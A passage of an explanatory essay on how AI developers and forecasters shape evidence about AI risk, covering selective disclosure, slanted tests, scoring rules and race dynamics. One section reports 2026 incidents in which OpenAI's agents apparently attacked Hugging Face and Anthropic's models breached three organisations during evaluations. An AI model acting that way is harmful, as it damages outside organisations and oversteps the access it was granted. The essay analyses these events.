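Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's where outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Every large AI developer measures its models' coding ability, so a missing coding score probably means that publishing it would cost something. Few outsiders know whether a developer has tested a model for a willingness to deceive its users, so they can infer much less from a missing result.

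A government could therefore reduce concealment without forcing anyone to publish a result, by requiring developers to announce which tests they have run.

### Choosing a test that gives the right answer often enough

A developer that publishes every result can still influence readers through its choice of tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its outcome truthfully. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, convicts if that probability reaches 50%, and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get a conviction.

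As in the earlier example, the government starts out believing that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and restricts it if that chance reaches 50%. Suppose the developer wants restriction. Out of 1,000 models, its best test would flag all 300 dangerous ones and 300 of the 700 safe ones. A flagged model then has a 50% chance of being dangerous, so the government restricts it. The government restricts 60% of models, whereas with a perfect test it would restrict 30%.

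No test can do better for this developer. The government will act on a flag only if at least half of the flagged models are dangerous. Only 300 models are dangerous, so the test can flag at most 600.

The government acts sensibly here but gains nothing from the test. It wrongly restricts 300 safe models, whereas without a test it would have wrongly released 300 dangerous ones. The honest test in the earlier example, which was right nine times in ten, led to only 100 mistakes.

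The slanted test works where a bare warning would not, because it clears 400 safe models. The government can therefore see that a flagged model is more likely to be unsafe.

The same method works for a developer that wants to release its model. Suppose the government approves a model only if the chance of danger is at most 10%, which makes sense if it considers a dangerous release nine times as harmful as a needless restriction. Without evidence it would block every model. The developer picks a test that passes every safe model and as many dangerous ones as the government will tolerate. If a share *x* of the dangerous models pass, the limit is

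300*x* / (700 + 300*x*) = 10%, so *x* ≈ 26%

About 78 dangerous models pass along with the 700 safe ones. A stricter limit forces the developer to use a better test:

| Highest chance of danger the government accepts | Dangerous models the test can pass | Models approved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 875 |
| 10% | 26% | 778 |
| 5% | 12% | 737 |
| 1% | 2% | 707 |

If the government accepts any model with less than a 50% chance of danger, a developer that wants its model released should not test it. The government already believes the chance is 30%, so it would approve the model without a test, and a test could only reduce the chance of approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow state the general condition that a sender can gain from a test only if the receiver would not already do what the sender wants. A government that approves models by default therefore discourages such developers from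 looking for danger.

It can also help if developers are unsure how strict the government is. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be 10% or 5%. A test designed for the 10% limit gets 778 of 1,000 models approved if the limit is 10% and none if it is 5%, an average of 389. A test designed for the 5% limit gets 737 approved in either case. The developer will therefore choose the test designed for the 5% limit, although it may fairly complain that it doesn't know the rule.

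### System cards and unpublished results

Developers present much of their evidence in [system cards](), which Frontier AI Auditing defines as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risks.

An AI system's developer usually writes its system card and decides which tests to run, what counts as a pass and which results to include. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide a result once it has one and that the receiver knows how the test works, but readers of a system card often can't rely on either assumption.

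Suppose a developer runs the earlier test, which misses a dangerous model one time in ten, on five versions of a model and publishes only the best result. If the errors are independent, a dangerous model gets at least one clean result 41% of the time. A reader who thinks the developer ran the test once will put the chance of danger at 4.5% after a clean report, but the true figure is about 15%. Even though the published result is genuine, it would lead a government that accepts at most a 10% chance of danger to approve the model by mistake.

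*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes questions meant to expose selective reporting. They cover whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and whether the published results come from a version other than the released one. They also cover who received the results at each stage, and what the developer has done about the "file-drawer" risk that some evaluations are never published. One suggested safeguard is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential test plan, which can later be used to prove that the plan existed. In Dye's model, this would make readers think it more likely that the developer has results, and so make them more suspicious if it reports none.

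A developer can also promise, before it knows its test results, to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 64% for the transparency of its evaluation results. Under that framework, the company commits to publishing relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification, while avoiding security risks and protecting commercially sensitive information. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company decides when they apply, so it can still withhold a result that would harm it if published.

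Providers can sometimes exploit pass marks without hiding anything. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 10% for each of two groups of users. One model errs 5% of the time for the first group and 14% for the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, has an error rate of 9.5% for both groups and passes. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator can deter all failing providers and keep all compliant ones essentially only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. If the regulator tightens the rule to exclude such mixtures, it will also shut out some compliant providers. Checklists that require a provider to pass every item are especially prone to this problem.

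*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reasons to disclose selectively and warns of "safetywashing", in which a company meets formal measures that do little for safety. It argues that selective disclosure becomes harder if a model's documentation has to agree with its licence and acceptable-use rules, and it recommends outside audits.

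Outside reviewers can report what a developer would rather leave out, but the developer first has to give them access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much these reviewers should publish. If they publish nothing, developers may be more willing to take part, but the public cannot judge the review and puts no pressure on the developer to fix any problems the reviewers found. One compromise is to give the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details, while the reviewers keep control of the report. Readers would learn that evidence exists even from a bare announcement that a review took place.

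### An experiment on partial disclosure

Erlei and colleagues tested how well people use incomplete information about AI systems. They built a "market for lemons", the economists' term for a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones.

The 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a hotel review was fake, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a skin image showed cancer. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

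Six groups had 50 people each. Some of these groups saw only the systems' names, and others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine lemons and also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty.

Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer, up to 300 per task. With three lemons, the accuracy label raised earnings by about 36 coins per task, a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. With six lemons, it added about 24 coins. With nine, it added 8 coins, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance, while full information added about 91.

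The accuracy label did not make people use AI more often, but it helped them avoid poor systems when they did. People with full information still delegated only 58% of their decisions to AI, although they could see which system was 90% accurate. Without labels, participants overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and they hardly improved with practice.

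Unravelling depends on readers working out what to infer when a seller withholds information, which will be hard for people who misjudge how common bad products are. But the experiment does not test unravelling itself, because the researchers decided what each group saw and no seller chose to hide anything. It does show that a single accurate figure can help buyers even when some bad products score well on it, as long as not too many do.

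### The incident disclosures of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed security incidents involving their own systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report on the incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta made a disclosure on 5 August, and Google did so in September after a press report. OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about an incident involving the country's Medicare portal.

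Three companies disclosed within about three weeks, which looks a little like unravelling. Once OpenAI's incident was public, people had reason to wonder about the other developers, and a company with a moderately bad record might have preferred publishing it to letting them imagine something worse.

The order of the announcements does not fit unravelling well, though, because unravelling starts with the companies that have the best news. The first announcements should have come from developers that had checked their records and found nothing, but the sequence began with a serious incident that the victim reported. Google's disclosure followed a press report, which suggests that outside discovery mattered more than what people inferred from its silence.

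The rival explanation is that the first case prompted other companies to review their records. If a company found an old incident this way and then announced it, the company had not been hiding the incident. In Dye's model, it had moved from having no evidence to having some.

Both explanations could be true, because silence becomes more suspicious once people know that companies are reviewing their records. If the public's estimate of the chance that a company knows about its own incidents rose from 50% to 90%, the cutoff for publishing in Dye's model would fall from 0.41 to 0.24. Companies with scores between those two values would start to publish.

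One company's disclosure can also make another's less likely. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that, under some conditions, senders reveal more in response to one another when hiding information harms them, and less when disclosing it harms them. Reporters looking for further incidents would make hiding them riskier, which would fit the run of announcements in July and August. The result applies only loosely, because each company's incidents are largely its own.

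Smith notes that managers publish bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for keeping quiet. Some companies may also have had a legal duty to report it.

OpenAI's delay in telling Australia shows that one disclosure does not automatically lead to another, even within the same company. The delay may not have been deliberate concealment, since a company may need time to establish what happened. The cost of disclosing can also fall over time, for instance once the affected organisation has secured its systems. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu suggests that falling costs could help explain why firms report some results late.

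The most useful evidence would be the dates when Anthropic, Meta and Google first learned of their incidents. With those dates, readers could tell whether a company that announced an incident in July had known since April and withheld the news for three months, or had found it in a July review and published it within weeks.

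## How rewards and influence bend forecasters' numbers

No one can check a forecast until the event happens or the deadline passes, so anyone who wants honest forecasts can pay forecasters afterwards, based on their accuracy. A proper scoring rule sets the payments so that forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. This works only if forecasters care only about the payment, are sure to receive it, and cannot affect the event. Forecasts about AI often don't meet these conditions.

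### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950. If a forecaster states a probability of *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects this penalty:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*

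= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster controls only (*r* − *p*)², which is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting *p* is best. The remainder, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when *p* is 50%.

Under this rule, misstating a belief by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, and misstating it by one point adds only 0.0001. A forecaster with any other reason to misstate the number will therefore do so at least slightly.

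Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, instead uses a logarithmic rule, which awards points according to the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. This rule is also proper, but it has no maximum penalty, so in principle someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens loses infinitely many points.

### When the forecaster cares about the decision

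Suppose a forecaster gains *k* for each unit of stated probability, perhaps because a higher figure brings stricter rules that the forecaster wants. (Here *k* is a benefit, not Kartik's cost of lying.) The forecaster then chooses *r* to maximise

*kr* − (*r* − *p*)², which gives *r* = *p* + *k*/2

At *k* = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 10% reports 20%. The forecaster gains 0.02 from the extra 10 percentage points and loses 0.01 in accuracy. As in Kartik's model, readers who know the incentive can work out what the forecaster believes, except when the report is at the top of the scale.

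If the organiser multiplies the penalty for inaccuracy by ten, the exaggeration shrinks from 10 points to one. But a forecaster who thinks a higher number could help prevent a catastrophe may care more about that than about any penalty an organiser could impose.

Exaggeration can be much larger when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a government restricts a model if an expert puts the risk at 50% or more, and the expert would gain 0.1 from the restriction. An expert who believes the risk is 20% would lose 0.09 by saying 50%, which is less than the gain. Any expert who believes the risk is between about 18% and 50% will say 50%.

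Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, showed how to remove this incentive. The decision-maker pays the expert according to a proper score, minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. In this example, the government would deduct 0.1 from the expert's payment whenever it restricted the model. The expert would then gain nothing from swaying the decision, so the proper score would make honest reporting the best strategy. The expert doesn't need to know the government's threshold in advance, as long as the government promises to make the right deduction for whatever it decides. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction would weaken the motive to misreport but not remove it.

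The scheme requires the government to know how much the expert values each decision. Boutilier proved that a small error in the government's estimate leaves only a small incentive to misreport. If the government deducts 0.09 instead of 0.1, only experts who believe the risk is less than 10 percentage points below the threshold gain by reporting 50%. Those misreports do limited harm, because the government is almost indifferent between its options near the threshold.

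Experts must also be willing to take part. An expert who expects the government to restrict the model anyway can keep the full benefit by staying silent, so the government may have to pay up to 0.1 to get a forecast. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts whose interests match the decision-maker's or are small by comparison. This rules out many of the people who know most about advanced AI. A laboratory employee might have millions of dollars in shares at stake, and a campaigner's interest in the decision may not be financial.

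### When only the winner is paid

Few organisers pay every forecaster by score. Most rank them and reward those at the top, which gives forecasters a reason to be extreme.

Suppose 100 people all believe there is a 70% chance that an AI system will pass an exam this year. One prize goes to whoever has the lowest Brier penalty, and the organiser draws lots to break ties. If everyone says 70%, each person has a 1% chance of winning. If one person says 100% and the rest stay honest, that person wins if the system passes, so their chance of winning is 70%.

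The others have the same incentive, so everyone stops answering honestly. In one equilibrium, 70 people say 100% and 30 say 0%. Each still has a 1% chance of winning, and nobody can improve it by changing their answer. The average answer is 70%, so a reader who sees only the average is not misled, but a journalist who interviews one contestant is, because none of the 100 people states what they believe.

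This happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, run by the data science company Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues proved in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that a contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot make honesty strictly best in every case. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the truth.

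Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. The odds must rise with the forecaster's own proper score, fall with the scores of the others, and add up to 100%. With *n* forecasters, and scores equal to one minus the Brier penalty, this formula meets all three conditions:

chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) / *n*

If all 100 people say 70%, each has a 1% chance of winning. Someone who says 100% instead has a 1.09% chance if the system passes and a 0.49% chance if it fails, which averages 0.91% if the system has a 70% chance of passing. Exaggerating now lowers a forecaster's chance of winning, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A lottery on a single question also gives the best forecaster only slightly better odds than anyone else.

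For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version guarantees honesty only if forecasters think the answers to the questions are independent of each other. Questions about AI rarely meet that condition, since fast progress on one test usually makes fast progress on others more likely.

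Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, also found that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used an improper scoring rule at the time, so a forecaster could sometimes get a better expected score by entering a probability far above the one they believed. The top 2% of forecasters on Good Judgment Open could also be invited to become professional "superforecasters", which gave forecasters a reason to compete for rank.

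Scores also affect which questions people answer. A forecaster with an average Brier penalty of 0.09 can protect it by skipping every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, because even someone who knew that probability exactly would expect a higher penalty on those questions. Answering more questions earned more points on Metaculus, and Sempere and Lawsen thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median every time. Copied forecasts make the crowd look more certain than it is and slow its response to news. Contestants also have a reason to withhold evidence, because sharing it helps their rivals.

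### Reputation and attention

Most people who make public forecasts about AI have reputations to protect but are not competing in a contest. In 2006, the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared how wanting to seem well informed and competing for a prize affect forecasts.

Wanting to seem well informed pulls forecasts towards the consensus. Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 2030. Giving each equal weight, the forecaster honestly expects AGI in 2035. An audience that trusts the forecaster will infer from "2035" that the private evidence pointed to 2030, and will later judge the forecaster by how accurate that evidence proved. Because the forecaster expects AGI in 2035, they would rather the audience think their evidence pointed to 2035. Reporting mid-2037, halfway between 2035 and the consensus, would give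 that impression.

When forecasters shade their numbers towards the consensus, audiences learn to allow for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that in equilibrium the shading disappears and forecasts become imprecise instead, much like the broad categories in Crawford and Sobel's model. Competing for a prize pushes forecasters away from the consensus, and they exaggerate whatever they know that others don't, because being right earns little when many others are right too.

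Economists have found both patterns among professionals. In a 1999 study of twenty years of American growth forecasts, David Laster and colleagues found that the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. Harrison Hong and colleagues reported in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and were more likely to lose their jobs after a bold forecast. Owen Lamont found in 2002 that economic forecasters became more radical, and less accurate, as they grew older and better established. If a junior researcher and a famous professor hold the same belief about AI, the junior researcher may therefore give a forecast closer to the consensus, and the professor one further from it.

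The consensus that forecasters conform to may be that of a small group. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that, among people who work on AI safety, stating a high probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", has become a way to show commitment to the cause. If they are right, a forecast that looks bold to outsiders can be an act of conformity within the forecaster's own group.

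Attention also depends on what happens. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, describe earlier work on the "forecaster's dilemma": the public looks back at forecasts mainly after a disaster, so people who always predict calamity seem more skilled than they are. Suppose a forecaster's score counts *w* times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Under the Brier rule, the best report becomes

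*r* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If *w* is 5, a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of disaster should say 36%.

### Early answers and the end of the world

Impatience can distort forecasts in the same way as attention. The question "Will an AI system prove this theorem before 2030?" can resolve as "yes" at any time, but as "no" only at the end of 2029. A forecaster who prefers to be rewarded soon will give extra weight to "yes". Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of an early proof and a 10% chance of a late one, and values an early reward 30% more than a late one. Hoga and Lehmann's formula gives a best report of

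(0.30 + 0.20 × 0.30) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 34%

instead of the 30% the forecaster believes.

The effect grows with longer horizons. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within 20 years and thinks it equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. They discount future rewards by 5% a year, and the organiser pays them when AGI arrives, using a version of the Brier score for whole distributions. They maximise their expected discounted reward by reporting a 62% chance of AGI within ten years, although they believe 50%, and a median of 7.6 years instead of ten.

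Hoga and Lehmann tested whether forecasters behave like this by comparing two kinds of yes-or-no question on Metaculus. Of these, 775 had a fixed answer date, as with an election. The other 798 could be settled early, but only if the event happened. Among forecasts of 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of forecast made by each of 202 active users, adjusting for differences in topic. For events that happened 30% of the time, forecasts averaged 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could happen early. For events that happened 70% of the time and could happen early, forecasts averaged 79%.

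Impatience may not be the whole explanation. People might simply expect too much change, which would make their forecasts too high when a question asks whether something will happen and too low when it asks whether something will *not* happen. Hoga and Lehmann point out this reversal but consider it implausible that a mental bias would cause it. Whatever the cause, the pattern matters for AI, because most questions about AGI can resolve early as "yes" but not as "no". The data mostly covered forecasts for less than a year ahead, so they do not show how large the effect is over decades.

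Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask about a fixed date and pay nobody until then. An organiser could also increase later rewards to offset impatience, but would need to know how impatient each forecaster is.

Neither method works for human extinction, because forecasters who correctly predict it won't be alive to be rewarded. This makes *w* zero in the attention formula, so the best report is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. Honestly reporting a belief of 20% can only hurt the forecaster, since anyone who checks the forecast will be living in a world where humanity survived.

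Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for the event by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. If careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, and nobody has a better way to guess what the others will say, the best strategy is to think carefully and report the result. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

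The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Reciprocal scoring rewards conformity. A participant who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other participants' median to be 0.4% can expect to score best by reporting 0.4%. If every participant is in this position, they will all report 0.4% and all receive the top score. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the medians published after the tournament could now anchor later panels, whose agreement would then reflect the earlier result more than any new evidence.

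The tournament shows little sign of conformity. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, a far wider spread than conformity would produce. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed". People may have stated their real beliefs despite the scoring rule, or disagreed about what the others would say.

### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can change the chance of the event it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips that became a target for the whole industry. They expect optimistic forecasts of AGI to attract money and talent in the same way, which could bring AGI sooner. Warnings can make an event less likely by prompting precautions.

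In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's belief once it is public. They treat this as the standard of honesty because readers can rely on such a forecast.

Suppose officials respond to warnings, so that once a forecaster publishes the probability *r*, the chance of an AI disaster is 0.4 − 0.3*r*. If the forecaster says 0%, nobody acts and the chance is 40%. A report of 100% brings it down to 10%. The fixed point is where the report equals the chance it produces:

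*r* = 0.4 − 0.3*r*, so *r* = 0.4 / 1.3 ≈ 0.31

The Brier score does not lead the forecaster to this number. With 0.4 − 0.3*r* in place of *p*, the expected penalty is

0.4 − 1.1*r* + 1.6*r*², which is lowest at *r* = 1.1 / 3.2 ≈ 0.34

When the forecaster publishes 34%, the chance of disaster falls to 30%, so the best-scoring report overstates the danger by more than 4 points. Overstating the danger improves the forecaster's score because a stronger warning makes the disaster rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore change *p*(1 − *p*), which was fixed in the earlier proof.

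A forecast that helps bring about the event creates the opposite incentive. Suppose predictions of early AGI attract investment, so that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.2 + 0.3*r*, where *r* is the forecaster's reported probability. A report of about 29% would match the chance it produces, but a report of 12.5% gets the best expected Brier score, even though the true chance is then about 24%. The forecaster gains by under-reporting because a lower report makes the event less likely, and so easier to predict.

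For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that the gap between the report and the true chance is at most the strength of the forecaster's influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. Both examples reach this limit, which in the second is 0.3 × 0.375, or about 11 percentage points.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rules bring the forecaster's best report as close as the organiser likes to the event's probability once the report is made. But under those rules, the organiser might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can bring the two arbitrarily close. In the researchers' simulations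 of forecasts over five outcomes, errors of 5 to 10 percentage points or more were common.

A forecast can also have several fixed points, which are values that would be accurate once published. In one example, a newspaper's prediction affects whether a bank's customers withdraw their money, and the probability of a bank run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, although the 90% forecast would probably ruin the bank.

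A forecaster who cares more about lives than scores has a stronger reason to misreport. In the disaster example, saying 100% reduces the chance of disaster to its minimum of 10%, but the forecast will look wrong nine times out of ten. Sempere and Lawsen raise the same conflict over Ebola, where the forecast that minimises deaths may not be the most accurate. Successful warnings can therefore look like false alarms and damage the reputations of the people who gave them.

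Spreading influence over many people reduces the distortion. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the price ends up close to a fixed point. A large panel should behave similarly, since no member can move public opinion much alone. A forecast by the head of an AI company, or a widely read scenario such as *AI 2027*, can move opinion on its own and so remains open to the distortion.

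Organisers can also ask for a separate forecast for each way officials might respond. Sarma and colleagues recommend these conditional questions because the answers show officials what a decision would change. In the disaster example, the forecaster would say 40% if officials ignore the warning and 10% if they heed it fully. But organisers can score only the forecast for the response officials choose, and the forecaster may be able to influence that choice.

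### Problems by panel

The table matches these problems to the main sources of AI forecasts. The rules for Metaculus date from 2021 to 2024, and those for Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell date from 2021, so the platforms may have changed them since.

| Source of forecasts | What forecasters gain | Distortions to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Points soon after the answer is known; prizes for the top few in some tournaments | Dates that are too early; copying the crowd; extreme answers in tournaments |
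| Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell | A high rank, under a rule that was not proper | Exaggeration; avoiding hard questions; withholding evidence |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Rewards for matching others' forecasts and for persuading them | Conformity to the expected median |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Nothing for accuracy | Careless answers; a sample skewed by who replies |
| Executives and well-known researchers | Attention, investment and influence over policy | Numbers chosen for their effect on decisions |

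On Metaculus, forecasters' impatience for rewards should make their AGI dates too early. The probability they give to extinction should be too low, because they couldn't collect a reward if it happened. A reader who combines the two forecasts can't assume that they are biased in the same direction.

Surveys have no scoring rule that could distort answers, but they also give respondents no reason to think hard. Unpaid, anonymous respondents have little to gain by lying, so surveys can still be evidence of what researchers believe. For that purpose, Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' guesses and publish the totals.

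### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Even honest forecasters may have no good basis for their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is true of forecasts of AI extinction, and that governments should not base policy on them. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but say that nobody has given a good justification for these probabilities, and that a government needs one before it restricts people's freedom.

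They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining data on thousands of small impacts with the physics of explosions, but AI has no comparable theory. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the estimate at the experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the one at the superforecasters' lower quartile. The written explanations were mostly speculation about how an AI system might behave, without quantitative models.

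They think a good track record would not settle whom to trust, because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never says less than 1%. Being 95% sure that the first would score better would take about 100 million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

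Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule. Someone who suspects a forecaster of exaggerating small risks can also test for it directly. If the forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the 1% figure is probably too high, because a correct one would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

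Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published probabilities are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that logarithmic scoring penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an uncertain forecaster will choose the higher end of their range.

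A forecaster torn equally between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it is also the forecaster's honest overall probability. This weakens the argument that scoring distorts forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might understate the risk. They argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI, because they use the numbers to limit other people's freedom. A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. People exposed to a danger they never agreed to could also demand a justification.

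Sarma and colleagues do not address the essay directly, but they agree that AGI forecasters have no track record on the question and that specific dates deserve little trust. They think governments can still treat AI forecasts as descriptions of situations that are plausible and serious enough to plan for, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

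This works well for cheap preparations, such as emergency plans or better monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, so the two sides may agree on much of what governments should do first. They disagree about costly measures, such as halting AI development, where the size of the risk matters.

Under the threshold formula from the opening example, a government that considers a catastrophe 99 times as harmful as a needless restriction should restrict AI once the probability of catastrophe reaches 1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below that threshold, and the experts' median of 3% is above it. A government that distrusts both figures still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and its decision implies a judgement about whether the risk has reached 1%.

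## Warnings between competing developers

AI developers direct their claims about risk at one another as well as at governments and the public. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why developers that would all like to slow down find it so hard. Part of the difficulty is that a developer gains when its rivals slow down, so those rivals have reason to doubt its warnings.

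### Why a rival's warning is suspect

The model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a rough idea of how much a developer could gain from a false warning. Developers compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them scared the other two into a six-month delay while it kept working, its chance would rise to about 44%. Gan chose the 1.08 multiplier to fit an assumed speed of racing, so the 44% figure is only illustrative.

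Suppose one developer warns another that a training method they both use produces dangerous models. With the numbers from the opening example, a warning the recipient trusted would raise its belief in the danger from 30% to 79%, well above the 50% at which it would delay its own model. If half of all possible senders would warn regardless of their test results, the recipient's belief would rise only to about 43%, and it would not delay.

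A government in the same position can at least ask several developers what they found. This check is less reliable for a developer, because the competitors it would ask all gain if it slows down.

### Early warnings that nobody acts on

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes two competing developers that each have a private early-warning system. Each developer decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

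The first result is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is a lag between a cause and its effect). Developers fear losing their position in the race, so they won't act until the risk is very high, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the safety project costs a developer 50, and skipping it costs 100 if the danger is real. A developer without rivals would start the project if it put the chance of danger at 50% or more. Now suppose there are two developers, and one that does the project alone loses business worth 40 to its rival. Each developer then does better to skip the project unless the chance of danger is at least 90%, whatever its rival does.

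If both developers' tests raise an alarm, each puts the chance of danger at 79% and skips the project. Each expects to lose 79, although each would lose only 50 if both did the project. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies. It quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

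Sharing evidence could get the two developers out of the trap. Two independent alarms raise the estimated probability of danger to 97%, which is enough for both to act. But if each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other would warn whatever its test showed, its own alarm and the rival's warning together raise the estimate to only 87%, and neither acts. The suspicion is reasonable because a developer whose own test was clean could gain 40 by claiming an alarm and skipping the project once its rival had started it.

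The paper's second result is that developers can destroy trust in the evidence they share by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe, even if every result they show is genuine.

In the earlier example, a developer tested five versions of a model and published only the best result. It could instead show a rival only the most alarming one. A rival that suspects this should raise its belief that the model is dangerous from 30% to only 51%, because even a safe model will often give a false alarm in five tests. With ten tests, the figure would be 40%. A developer that got four alarms in five tests would therefore make its warning much weaker by leaving out the clean result, since showing all five would raise the rival's belief above 99%.

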